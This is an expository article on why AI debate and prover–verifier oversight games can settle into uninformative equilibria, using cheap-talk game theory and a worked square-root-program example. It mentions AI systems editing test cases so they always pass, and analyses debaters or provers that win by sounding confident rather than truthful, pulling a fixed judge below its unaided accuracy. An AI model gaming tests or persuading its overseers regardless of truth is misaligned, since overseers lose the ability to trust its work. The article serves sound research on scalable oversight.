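# Uninformative equilibria in AI debate and prover–verifier games when the judge is also trained

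## What is an oversight game, and when does a message carry no information?

In an oversight game, one or more capable but untrusted AI systems send messages to a weaker judge, who then gives a verdict. Researchers study these games as a possible solution to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer easily assess. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in terms of a function that gives the right answer to every question. An AI system can compute this function but its overseers cannot, yet they have to teach a model to compute it and then check that the model does.

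Developers get much of their training signal from tasks that a computer can mark, such as numerical problems, formal proofs and code with test cases. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out that automatic marking becomes harder to provide as tasks grow broader. It can fail even in programming, where systems in slightly misconfigured training environments often edit the test cases so that they always pass. Humans then have to judge the work, but it may be too long or too subtle for them to judge directly. In an oversight game, AI systems argue about the work, and the judge assesses only their arguments.

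The rules reward a debater for winning the verdict, whether or not its statements are true, so its arguments may not give the judge any useful information. Play can settle into an uninformative equilibrium, a stable pattern in which the messages do not make the judge's verdict more accurate.

### Debate and the prover–verifier game

Consider a program that should return the square root, rounded down, of any 64-bit number. Checking one output takes two multiplications, but there are about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so checking them all at a billion tests a second would take almost 600 years. Suppose that 30 of every 100 such programs contain a bug, which shows on a single input that could be any of them. The code is too tangled for the judge to learn anything by reading it, and the judge has time for only a thousand test runs. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024)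 uses a similar case, in which a trusted but weaker system has to decide whether code from a powerful one meets its specification.

In game theory, the state is the fact the judge has to find out, which here is whether the program has a bug. A message is anything a player sends the judge, such as a claim, an argument, or an input on which the program supposedly fails. The verdict is the judge's answer. A strategy is a player's complete plan for every situation it may face.

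Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a game for two debaters in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Both debaters see a question and state their answers. They take turns making short statements, up to some limit, and the judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater maximises its probability of winning. The debaters may give the same answer in this game, but they defend opposite answers in the version that Lechner and colleagues study. In a debate about the square-root program, Alice claims that the code is correct and Bob claims that it has a bug. Bob names an input, Alice replies that the program's output for that input is right, and the judge runs the program once.

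Debate can also settle questions that no single message would. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes up to some huge number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and they repeat this until one number remains, which the judge tests for primality. A dispute over 2^64 numbers ends after 64 halvings. The method works only if the judge can carry out that last test. The hope behind debate is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a particular setting as an empirical question.

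The prover–verifier game needs only one untrusted system. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the verifier earns a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover earns a reward whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that answer is wrong. If "yes" means that the square-root program has a bug, the two players' interests coincide on faulty programs and conflict on correct ones. In one of the paper's experiments, the question was whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. When there was no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most plus-like patch it could find, and the verifier answered "no".

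### Best replies, equilibria and proofs

A best reply is a strategy that earns a player the most, on average, given what the others are doing. Suppose the prover writes "this program has a bug" about every program. The verifier's best reply is to ignore the message and answer "no bug" unless one of its own thousand tests fails, which makes it right about 70% of the time. If the prover instead sends the failing input whenever one exists, and a random input otherwise, the verifier's best reply is to run the program on that input and answer "bug" only if the output is wrong, which makes it right every time.

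In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The square-root game has at least two. In one, the prover sends failing inputs and the verifier runs them. The verifier already has a perfect score, and the prover already wins on all 30 faulty programs and has no message that would win on the other 70. In the other, the prover writes the same sentence every time and the verifier ignores it. The prover gains nothing by switching to failing inputs, because the verifier would not run them, and the verifier gains nothing by reading the messages, because they are the same for every program. Game theorists call this second kind a babbling equilibrium, and one always exists in games where messages don't directly affect payoffs and can't be checked.

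Irving and colleagues suggested that if refuting lies is easier than telling them, both agents in a debate might try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible in all Nash equilibria. Uninformative equilibria cast doubt on whether this would be true of all of them.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, knowing that the follower will choose its best reply. If the verifier leads and commits to ignoring messages, it will be right about 70% of the time. If it commits to running whatever input arrives, the prover's best reply is to send real failures, and the verifier will always be right. A verifier that looks ahead therefore commits to running the inputs, and the babbling outcome disappears. Anil and colleagues proved that it matters a good deal who leads.

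A dominant strategy gives an even stronger guarantee because it is a best reply whatever the other players do. Li and colleagues designed a debate protocol in which following the rules honestly is dominant for both debaters. An earlier protocol, prover–estimator debate, had only a Stackelberg guarantee, meaning that each dishonest strategy has a reply that defeats it, but the reply may depend on the strategy in complicated ways. Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable when honesty is dominant. Both guarantees take the judge's behaviour as given.

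Completeness and soundness come from the theory of interactive proofs. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) founded this theory, with a prover of unlimited computing power and a verifier of limited power. A verifier is complete if, for every true claim, some prover can convince it. It is sound if no prover can convince it of a false claim. For the claim "this program has a bug", a verifier that checks by running the program on the prover's input is both complete and sound. A verifier that believes every report of a bug is complete but not sound. One that always answers "no bug" is sound, because it never accepts a claim, but it is not complete. The verifier does roughly this in the babbling equilibrium, so soundness alone does not prevent uninformative play.

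Real verifiers make mistakes, and Hammond and Adam-Day include two error rates in their definitions. Given a true claim and a suitable prover, the verifier must accept with probability at least 1 − ε_c. Given a false claim, it must reject with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whichever prover it meets. They also require that ε_c + ε_s be less than 1, which rules out any verifier that accepts with the same probability p whatever it reads. Such a verifier rejects true claims with probability 1 − p and accepts false ones with probability p, so its two error rates add up to exactly 1. For cases where the verifier is a person, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) separates two sources of error: the check itself may pass a false claim, and the person may carry out the check incorrectly.

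Li and colleagues call a debate protocol complete if an honest Alice can always win when her claim is true, whatever Bob does. They call it sound if an honest Bob wins with overwhelming probability when her claim is false, whatever Alice does.

### Fixed and learned judges

A fixed judge keeps the same rule for reaching verdicts while the debaters or provers train. In practice, it is a person with settled instructions or a model with frozen weights. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the debate proposal, *AI safety via debate*, reports an experiment in which the fixed judge was a classifier trained in advance to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They could choose which pixels to show but could not falsify them. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when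 it saw random pixels, while the honest side won 88.9% of the debates.

A learned judge adapts its rule to the messages it receives during the game. Anil and colleagues train the prover and verifier networks together. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) trains in rounds, updating first the models that write the messages and then the verifier. Some judges fall between learned and fixed. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. That predictor is a learned judge while developers keep retraining it on verdicts about recent debates, and becomes a fixed one when they stop.

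Theory has mostly dealt with fixed judges. Lechner and colleagues criticise earlier work for analysing the game before a known judge and largely ignoring that debate is a training method. Their own model includes learning, but only by the debaters, who learn about a judge whose rule does not change.

A fixed judge is not guaranteed to give its best reply, so messages can leave it worse off than silence would. In one experimental condition in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though this drop was not quite significant by the usual standard (p = .068). A judge that always gave its best reply could not lose accuracy this way, because it could ignore the debate.

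### Two definitions of an uninformative message

Write Y for the true answer, M for the messages and X for what the judge already sees. On the statistical definition, M carries no information when M and Y are independent given X: once the judge has seen X, the same messages are equally likely whether the true answer is yes or no. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, use this definition for debate. An equivalent statement is that the conditional mutual information is zero:

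I(Y; M | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, M) = 0.

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the difference is the uncertainty about Y that the messages remove.

A message that carries no information in this sense cannot help any judge, however capable. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* for monitors that read a model's written reasoning, a problem with the same structure. An ideal reader's gain in accuracy is between 0 and √(2·I(Y; M | X)).

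The converse fails, because a message can carry information without improving the judge's verdicts. Suppose the judge cannot see the program and knows only that 30% of programs are faulty. A debater sounds worried about half of the programs, and 45% of those have a bug, compared with 15% of the rest. The debater's tone therefore carries about 0.08 bits of information about whether a program is faulty. But "no bug" is still the better verdict in both groups, so the judge is right 70% of the time, just as it would be without the debater. An equilibrium can therefore be uninformative, in the sense that the messages do not improve the verdicts, even when they carry some statistical information.

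The statistical definition suits games in which the debaters know facts that the judge does not. OpenAI distinguishes such debaters from those with abilities that the judge lacks, but its pixel experiment used missing knowledge as a stand-in for missing ability. Many later experiments did the same. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most of the positive findings on debate come from settings where the judge has no access to the reference material. However, scalable oversight is largely a problem of ability, and some studies treat it that way. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, the judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer.

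The statistical definition stops being useful once the judge sees the whole problem. The verifier of the square-root program sees the code, which determines whether there is a bug. Anil and colleagues assume more generally that the right answer is a function of the input the verifier sees. H(Y | X) is then zero before any message is sent, so I(Y; M | X) is zero for every possible message. By this definition, a message giving the one input on which the program fails is no more informative than a row of random letters.

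In *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity*, the cryptographers Goldreich and Petrank (1997) imagine that Alice sends Bob the prime factors of a large number they both already have. Bob learns nothing in the statistical sense, since the number determines its factors, but he can now do calculations that he couldn't do before. If Alice sends him random bits instead, he receives a lot of information in the statistical sense but nothing he could not have produced himself. Goldwasser and colleagues had already proposed that a message conveys knowledge when it transmits the result of a computation that the receiver could not perform.

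The computational definition applies this idea to verdicts. Let V be the set of decision rules that the judge can carry out, including rules that ignore the messages. The messages M carry no information for this judge if the best accuracy that any rule in V achieves from X and M together equals the best that any rule in V achieves from X alone. For the square-root program, V contains the rules that need at most a thousand test runs. Without messages, the best of these rules is right 70% of the time, and its random tests add less than one part in a million billion to its accuracy. With the failing input, the best rule is right 100% of the time.

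Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, worked out a measure in bits along the same lines. They replace entropy with the smallest average prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, that any predictor in V can reach, and they call the resulting quantity V-information. It equals ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible predictor. For a limited V, computation can create usable information, as when someone decrypts an intercepted message. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the measure to a reader who already has something to go on, which is the judge's position:

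I_V(M → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, M).

For the thousand-test verifier, the failing input lowers H_V from about 0.88 bits to zero, while the ordinary conditional mutual information is zero throughout.

On this definition, a message's value depends on who reads it. If the verifier cannot run the program but the prover still sends the failing input for a faulty program and a random input for a correct one, both inputs look like arbitrary 64-bit numbers. The same messages that brought a verifier able to run the program from 70% to 100% leave this one at 70%. For a verifier that cannot test them, they are cheap talk, meaning messages that do not directly affect payoffs, bind no one and cannot be verified.

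## Why does cheap talk always have an uninformative equilibrium?

In economists' models of cheap talk, a sender knows the state and a receiver has to act without knowing it. In an oversight game, the sender is the debater or prover and the receiver is the judge.

Cheap talk can work well when the players want the same thing. Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) uses the example of a company, Rayco, that has to give Sally either a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco thinks the two are equally likely. If her ability is high and she gets the demanding job, Sally earns 2 and Rayco earns 1. If her ability is low and she gets the undemanding job, she earns 1 and Rayco earns 3. If the job doesn't match her ability, both earn nothing. When Sally tells the truth and Rayco believes her, she averages 1.5 and Rayco averages 2.

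There is another equilibrium, in which Rayco ignores what Sally says and always gives her the undemanding job. She then averages 0.5 and Rayco averages 1.5. Both are worse off, but Sally can't improve matters by speaking honestly while Rayco ignores her, and listening wouldn't help Rayco because what she says has nothing to do with her ability.

### The proof

Let θ be the state, drawn from a known distribution p(θ). The sender sees θ and sends a message m, and the judge then takes an action a. The judge's payoff is u_J(a, θ) and the sender's is u_S(a, θ). Because talk is cheap, m appears in neither payoff. Let a₀ be the action that maximizes the judge's expected payoff when it knows only p(θ).

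Suppose first that the sender picks its message at random, sending each m with a probability q(m) that is the same in every state. By Bayes's rule, the probability of θ after the judge reads m is

P(θ | m) = p(θ)q(m) / q(m) = p(θ).

The judge has learned nothing, so a₀ is still its best action after every message, and ignoring the messages is a best reply.

Now suppose that the judge takes a₀ whatever it reads. In state θ the sender gets u_S(a₀, θ) from every message, so picking one at random is a best reply. Each strategy is then a best reply to the other, so together they form a Nash equilibrium.

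Suppose a verifier must judge 100 square-root programs, 30 of them faulty, without running them. If the prover tosses a coin to decide whether to report a bug, it reports one for about 15 of the faulty programs and 35 of the correct ones. A reported program is then faulty with probability 15/50, or 30%, which is what the verifier already believed. The verifier therefore answers "no bug" every time, so the prover gains nothing by changing how it reports.

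The proof makes no assumption about whether the players' interests conflict, so it applies to Sally and Rayco. It also covers two competing senders, since neither can gain by talking to a judge that ignores them both. Farrell and Rabin conclude that "it is always consistent with rationality to treat cheap talk as meaningless".

The proof depends on talk being cheap. If some messages reduce the sender's payoff more than others, the sender will no longer be willing to choose among them at random. If the judge can test messages, even a random one may be useful. For example, a verifier that can run the program has a tiny chance of finding the bug on an input that the prover picked at random.

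### A sender who exaggerates

Babbling is always an equilibrium, but whether a more informative equilibrium also exists depends on how far the players' interests diverge. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard analysis. In its simplest version, the state t is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. For example, t could be the quality of a piece of work that the judge grades. The judge loses (a − t)² when it gives the grade a, so it wants the grade to equal the quality. The sender loses (a − t − b)², so it wants a grade that is too high by b, its bias.

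Exact claims can't be part of an equilibrium. If the judge believed them, the sender would add b to each one, and if the judge subtracted something to correct for this, the sender would add that too. Vague claims can be part of one, because the only exaggerations available may be too large to benefit the sender.

Suppose the sender says "low" when t is below some cutoff c and "high" when it is above. The judge's best grade is the average quality of the work that comes with each message, which is c/2 for "low" and (1 + c)/2 for "high". A sender whose work is exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two grades, so the grade it wants, c + b, must lie halfway between them:

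c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the grades are 0.15 and 0.65. A sender whose work has quality 0.2 would like a grade of 0.3, but it tells the truth because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. The judge's average squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 when it ignores the sender and gives everything 0.5.

The same reasoning covers any number of messages. Because the sender is indifferent at each cutoff, each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. With N intervals, these increases alone add up to 2bN(N − 1), which must be less than 1 for the intervals to fit. At b = 0.1, three messages would give a sum of 1.2, which is too large. At b = 0.05, three messages do fit, and Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) work out the cutoffs in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*.

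| Bias b | Most messages possible | Cutoffs | Judge's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

At b = 1/4 the "low" interval shrinks to nothing, and for b ≥ 1/4 babbling is the only equilibrium. Below 1/4, babbling coexists with the equilibria in the table. Crawford and Sobel proved that under fairly general assumptions every equilibrium divides the states into intervals in this way. In a corrigendum to *Strategic Information Transmission*, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

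At b = 0.1 both players do better on average in the two-message equilibrium than under babbling, but a particular sender may still prefer babbling. For example, a sender whose work has quality 0.4 wants a grade of 0.5. It gets 0.5 under babbling and 0.65 in the two-message equilibrium.

### A sender who always wants acceptance

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender exaggerates but still prefers that better work get a better grade. A prover rewarded only for a "yes" has no reason to prefer an accurate verdict, because "yes" maximizes its reward in every state.

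Suppose a judge with no information of its own must accept or reject the claim "this program has a bug", which is true of 30 programs in 100. The judge earns 1 for a correct verdict, and the sender earns 1 if the judge accepts. If the sender reports a bug confidently for 20 of the faulty programs and 10 of the correct ones, and hesitantly for the rest, two-thirds of the confident reports are true. The judge would then accept the confident reports and reject the others, and it would be right 80% of the time. But the sender would then earn more by sounding confident about every program. Once it does, only 30% of confident reports are true, and the judge rejects them.

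The general argument takes a few lines. Let r(m) be the probability that the judge accepts after reading m. Whatever the state, the sender sends only messages for which r(m) is as large as possible. All the messages it uses must therefore have the same acceptance probability, r*. If the claim is true with probability p, the judge's accuracy is

p·r* + (1 − p)(1 − r*),

which is a weighted average of p and 1 − p. It can't exceed the larger of the two, and the judge could have reached that without reading anything. So no equilibrium improves the judge's accuracy.

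This ceiling also applies to a fixed judge, provided the sender has learned its best reply, and a fixed judge's accuracy can be well below it. If some phrasing persuades a fixed judge to call a program faulty 90% of the time, the sender will use it for every program. The judge will then be right about 27 of the 30 faulty programs but only 7 of the 70 correct ones, or 34% overall.

Some of these equilibria transmit information. For example, a worried tone might raise the judge's belief that a program is faulty from 30% to 45%. The judge still rejects every report, so its accuracy stays at 70% and the sender has no reason to change its tone.

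Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, developed the general theory of senders whose preferences don't depend on the state. They showed that an outcome is possible in equilibrium exactly when the judge's beliefs after the various messages average out to its original belief, and the judge has best replies that give the sender the same payoff whichever message it sends. In one of their examples, a think tank advises a lawmaker on whether to pass a single reform, which the think tank always favours. Neither the think tank nor the lawmaker can do better than with no information, as in the bug-report game.

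A third verdict can change this. In another of Lipnowski and Ravid's examples, the lawmaker can keep the status quo, pass reform 1 or pass reform 2. These outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 2 to the think tank, respectively. One reform is good and the other bad, with equal probability. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if it is at least 75% likely to be the good one, and is indifferent at exactly 75%, so without advice it keeps the status quo.

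If the lawmaker believed every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. But in one equilibrium, the think tank recommends reform 2 whenever it is the good reform and a third of the time when it isn't. A recommendation of reform 2 is then right exactly 75% of the time, and the lawmaker follows it half the time, which is worth 1 to the think tank on average. A recommendation of reform 1 is always right and always followed, which is also worth 1. Recommending reform 2 when it is the wrong choice makes that advice less reliable, and so less valuable to the think tank, which no longer has a reason to prefer giving it. The lawmaker gains because a third of the time it learns for certain that reform 1 is good.

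A sender may also be indifferent because it doesn't mind which of several favourable verdicts it gets. Lipnowski and Ravid analyse a seller who wants to sell one of several products and doesn't care which. Suppose there are two products, and the value of each to the buyer is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The value of the buyer's alternative to buying is drawn the same way, and the seller doesn't know it. Without advice, either product is worth 0.5 on average and the buyer buys half the time. If the seller truthfully names the better product, its average value is 2/3 and the buyer buys two-thirds of the time. The seller has no reason to lie, because the buyer is equally likely to buy whichever product the seller recommends.

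These informative equilibria depend on exact indifference. *Robust Communication* (2025) points out that a sender of this kind has no incentive to be honest and must be indifferent between all the messages in the equilibrium. Even a slight private preference for one verdict breaks that indifference, and if the preference is unrelated to the state, the message will be too. Diehl and Kuzmics (2013), in *The (non-) robustness of influential cheap talk equilibria*, studied a family of games in which the state has several dimensions and the sender's preferences don't depend on it. They found that only babbling survives when the judge is slightly uncertain about those preferences. Barton (2024), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, likewise found that persuasion is almost always impossible if the sender's preferences are statistically independent of the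 judge's.

Kuzmics and colleagues (2025) showed that, in games with two states, some equilibria survive when the sender's preferences are made to depend slightly on the state. At least one of these gives the sender its highest equilibrium payoff. In the think-tank game, that payoff is 1, which babbling can't provide.

### Attempts to rule out babbling

Many economists find babbling implausible when the players share a language and have some interest in common, so they have proposed refinements, which are rules for discarding implausible equilibria. The usual ones, such as the intuitive criterion, restrict what the judge may believe after a message that the sender never sends in equilibrium. They can't exclude any equilibrium outcome of a cheap-talk game because, as *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games* (Lai and Lim, 2018) explains, every such outcome also arises in an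 equilibrium where the sender uses all the messages. In the proof above, for example, the sender can send every message with positive probability, so that no message is unexpected.

Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, started instead from the fact that people understand new sentences. He assumed that for any set K of states, the sender can say "the state is in K" in words it doesn't use in equilibrium, and that the judge will understand. He called such a statement a neologism. It is credible if the sender strictly prefers being believed to its equilibrium payoff in every state in K, and does at least as well in equilibrium as it would if believed in every other state. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no credible neologism exists.

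Babbling between Sally and Rayco fails this test. If Rayco believes the statement "my ability is high", a high-ability Sally earns 2 instead of 0, while a low-ability Sally earns 0 instead of 1. Only a high-ability Sally wants to make the statement, so it is credible and Rayco should believe it.

The sender who always wants acceptance can make only three claims about a program. In the babbling equilibrium, the judge rejects every report because only 30% of programs are faulty.

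- "The answer is yes, there is a bug." If the judge believes this it will accept, so the sender wants to say it when there is a bug. It also wants to say it when there isn't, which breaks the second condition.
- "The answer is no." If the judge believes this it will reject, as it does already, so the sender gains nothing.
- "It could be either." The judge's belief stays at 30% and it rejects.

None of the three is credible, so babbling passes Farrell's test. The judge understands "the answer is yes" but has no reason to believe it.

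Even when interests partly coincide, Farrell's test can reject every equilibrium, leaving none that is neologism-proof. This happens in Crawford and Sobel's game with b = 0.1. Babbling fails the test because a sender with quality below 0.2 would gain by saying so, if believed. The two-message equilibrium also fails. If the judge believed the claim "my quality is above 0.633", it would give a grade of about 0.817, and exactly the senders for whom the claim is true would prefer that to 0.65.

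The neologism-proofness test sometimes excludes the informative equilibrium and keeps the babbling one. Lai and Lim ran laboratory games in which the sender was one of two equally likely types. In one game, both types earned 20 if they revealed themselves and 30 if the receiver stayed uninformed. Both types therefore wanted the receiver to believe the message "I could be either type", which made it credible, so full revelation failed the test. In a second game, one type earned 50 and the other 10 if the receiver stayed uninformed. Full revelation passed because the types no longer both wanted the receiver to stay uninformed. Across the treatments, subjects played fully revealing equilibria more often when those equilibria were neologism-proof.

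Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, proposed a condition called "no incentive to separate", which some equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's model always meets. The sender with the lowest state must do at least as well in equilibrium as it would if the judge knew its state. At b = 0.1, a sender with quality 0 wants a grade of 0.1. If the judge knew its quality, it would get a grade of 0 and a loss of 0.01. Babbling gives it a grade of 0.5 and a loss of 0.16, so babbling fails the condition. The two-message equilibrium gives it a grade of 0.15 and a loss of 0.0025, so it passes. Chen and colleagues proved that, under a regularity condition that this example meets, only the equilibrium with the most messages passes.

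When the sender always wants acceptance, the lowest state is the one in which the claim is false. A judge that knew the claim was false would reject it, which is the sender's worst outcome, so every equilibrium passes, including babbling. Chen and colleagues note that the same holds whenever the sender always prefers a higher action. They call such games "not interesting" because their only equilibrium outcome is uninformative. But a prover with a fixed preference for "yes" plays this kind of game with its judge.

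No other refinement could improve the judge's accuracy here, because a refinement only chooses among equilibria and none of the equilibria in this game improves it. This includes the refinement by Gordon and colleagues, which puts messages in a fixed order and allows only strategies that respect that order. In a different game, where both players want the action to match the state, combining this restriction with the removal of weakly dominated strategies eliminates an uninformative equilibrium that survives the standard refinements.

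### Making lies costly

Helping the judge of such a sender requires changing the game. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's model. The cost grows with the size of the lie and is multiplied by a number k. In the equilibria Kartik studied, senders with low states reveal them, while those with high states cluster on the highest messages. Almost every sender overstates its state, but the judge expects this and corrects for it. Senders come close to telling the truth as k grows, and more of them cluster on the highest messages as k shrinks towards zero.

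Even tiny costs of misreporting can matter when the players' interests partly coincide. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004) found that babbling isn't robust to small costs of this kind unless it is the only equilibrium of the cheap-talk game. Chen and colleagues showed that as lying costs vanish, equilibria in which higher states go with higher messages and higher actions can approach only cheap-talk equilibria that meet their condition.

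These results don't cover the sender who always wants acceptance, but that case is simple enough to solve directly. Suppose the sender says either "bug" or "no bug", gets 1 for an acceptance, and loses k for a false statement. Babbling is then no longer an equilibrium, because if the judge ignored the messages, the sender would tell the truth to avoid losing k, and the judge would do better to listen.

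Even so, the judge's verdicts may be no more accurate. When k is less than 1, there is an equilibrium in which the sender says "bug" about all 30 faulty programs and 30 of the 70 correct ones. Half of the 60 bug reports are true, so the judge is indifferent between accepting and rejecting them and can accept each with probability k. A false report then gains the sender k on average and loses it k for lying, so the sender is willing to lie about some correct programs and not others. The judge is right about the 40 programs that the sender calls correct and about half of the other 60, so its accuracy is 70%, the same as if it had read none of the reports.

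While k is below 1, no other equilibrium makes the judge more than 70% accurate. To beat 70%, the judge would have to accept one message every time and reject the other every time. The sender would then always send the accepted message, losing k to gain 1 whenever it was false, and the message would carry no information. Once k exceeds 1, the sender would lose more by lying than it would gain from acceptance, so it always tells the truth and the judge is always right. For this sender, a small penalty for lying removes babbling and makes the messages carry some information, but it doesn't make the judge's verdicts more accurate.

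One source of such costs that Kartik mentions is random checking followed by a penalty, as in tax audits. The expected cost of a lie is the chance of detection times the penalty. If audits catch one false bug report in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times what an acceptance is worth to the prover to deter lying. Someone must also be able to find out the truth about the audited programs, which may take far more work than the judge can put into an ordinary verdict.

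## When does debate before a fixed judge have an uninformative equilibrium?

Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate, pointed out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody shows the judge the coin. Such a judge can read the transcript but can't check any of it, so the debate is cheap talk with two senders.

Babbling requires a judge that ignores the messages, and a fixed judge might respond to them. Because a fixed judge's rule doesn't change, only the debaters choose strategies. In equilibrium, each debater wins as often as it can, given the judge's rule and the other debater's strategy.

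### A judge that can check nothing

Chen and colleagues studied multi-agent debate with a judge that chooses its rule first, knowing that the debaters will settle into whichever equilibrium is worst for it. Their main result on competitive debate is that the best such judge makes exactly as many errors as it would without the debate.

Half of the proof is short, because the judge can always ignore the transcript and so needn't do worse than it would without one. The other half has to show that no rule does better, which requires an equilibrium where the transcript is unrelated to the truth. Chen and colleagues argue that debaters of unlimited ability will each make the strongest case they can, then assert without proof that the transcript will be unrelated to the truth. This is correct for a judge that can check nothing, and the missing step is easy to supply.

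Suppose Alice argues that a claim is true, Bob argues that it is false, and both know which of them is right. The judge accepts the claim with probability r(a, b) when Alice follows debating plan a and Bob follows plan b, where a plan can cover any number of turns. Alice's payoff is r(a, b) and Bob's is 1 − r(a, b). For any given plans, neither payoff depends on whether the claim is true, because the judge sees only the transcript. The debaters therefore face the same zero-sum game either way.

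With finitely many plans, this game has at least one equilibrium, although the debaters may have to randomise. If they play the same equilibrium whether the claim is true or false, neither can gain by changing plans in either case, so this is an equilibrium of the whole debate. Each transcript then has the same probability in both cases, so no judge can learn from it whether the claim is true.

For example, suppose the claim is that a square-root program has a bug. This is true of 30 programs in 100, and the judge can't run the programs. The judge follows a rule based on how confident the debaters sound. The table gives the probability that the judge answers "bug".

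| | Bob sounds calm | Bob sounds confident |
|---|---|---|
| Alice sounds calm | 30% | 10% |
| Alice sounds confident | 70% | 40% |

This rule would work well if each debater sounded confident only when it was right. The judge would then answer "bug" for 70% of the faulty programs and 10% of the correct ones, and it would be right 84% of the time. But Alice and Bob each win more often by sounding confident, whatever the other does. Once they have learned this, both sound confident about every program. The judge then answers "bug" 40% of the time for faulty and correct programs alike, so it is right about 12 of the 30 faulty programs and 42 of the 70 correct ones, or 54% overall.

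### Why no equilibrium is better

Chen and colleagues describe their result as a worst case. Other researchers have found settings where competitive debate helps the judge, and they suggest that the debaters there reached a more informative equilibrium. But if the debaters know the answer and the judge cannot check anything, no equilibrium improves the judge's verdicts.

The reason is the minimax theorem. Every finite zero-sum game has a value v, meaning that Alice has a strategy that wins with probability at least v whatever Bob does, and Bob has a strategy that keeps that probability at or below v whatever Alice does. So Alice wins with probability exactly v in every equilibrium, which is 40% in the table. Since the game is the same whether the claim is true or false, the judge accepts true and false claims equally often. The judge's accuracy therefore can't exceed what it could reach without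 reading anything, as with a single sender who always wants acceptance.

The result also holds when only one debater knows the answer. If Alice knows it, she can still play the strategy that guarantees her a win rate of v, so she must win at least that often whether the claim is true or false. Bob can hold her average win rate to v, so she wins exactly that often in both cases.

A debate can be informative without any check if neither debater knows the answer alone. Suppose Alice and Bob each see only their own card, which is equally likely to show 0 or 1. Alice argues that the cards differ, and the judge accepts if the reported numbers differ. When Bob reports honestly, Alice wins half the time whatever she reports, so honesty is a best reply. The same holds for Bob, so honest reporting by both is an equilibrium in which the judge is always right. But this depends on each debater being exactly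 indifferent between reporting 0 and 1. If only 40% of cards show 1, Alice does better by always reporting 1, which differs from Bob's honest report 60% of the time.

When debate helps a judge in an experiment, it may be because the judge had some way to check the arguments, the debaters were not at equilibrium, or each debater held only part of the answer. Lechner and colleagues note that earlier models of learning to debate used a fixed payoff table and assumed that the equilibrium answer was correct. That assumption fails for debaters who know the answer when the judge has no way to check the arguments.

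### Ignored messages and persuasive messages

Chen and colleagues call the equilibrium in their proof a babbling equilibrium, a name that fits a judge that ignores the debaters. The judge in the example with the confident debaters instead responds strongly to what it reads. If Bob alone went back to sounding calm, the probability of a "bug" verdict would rise from 40% to 70%. Each debater has to argue as persuasively as it can just to cancel the other's effect on the judge.

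A judge that ignores the debate and always answers "no bug" is right 70% of the time, compared with 54% for a judge that two persuasive debaters pull in opposite directions. The transcripts also differ. Persuasive debaters produce polished, forceful arguments on both sides, which a reader might easily mistake for a healthy debate. When the judge ignores the debate, the debaters can write anything, including the truth, because nothing they write affects their reward.

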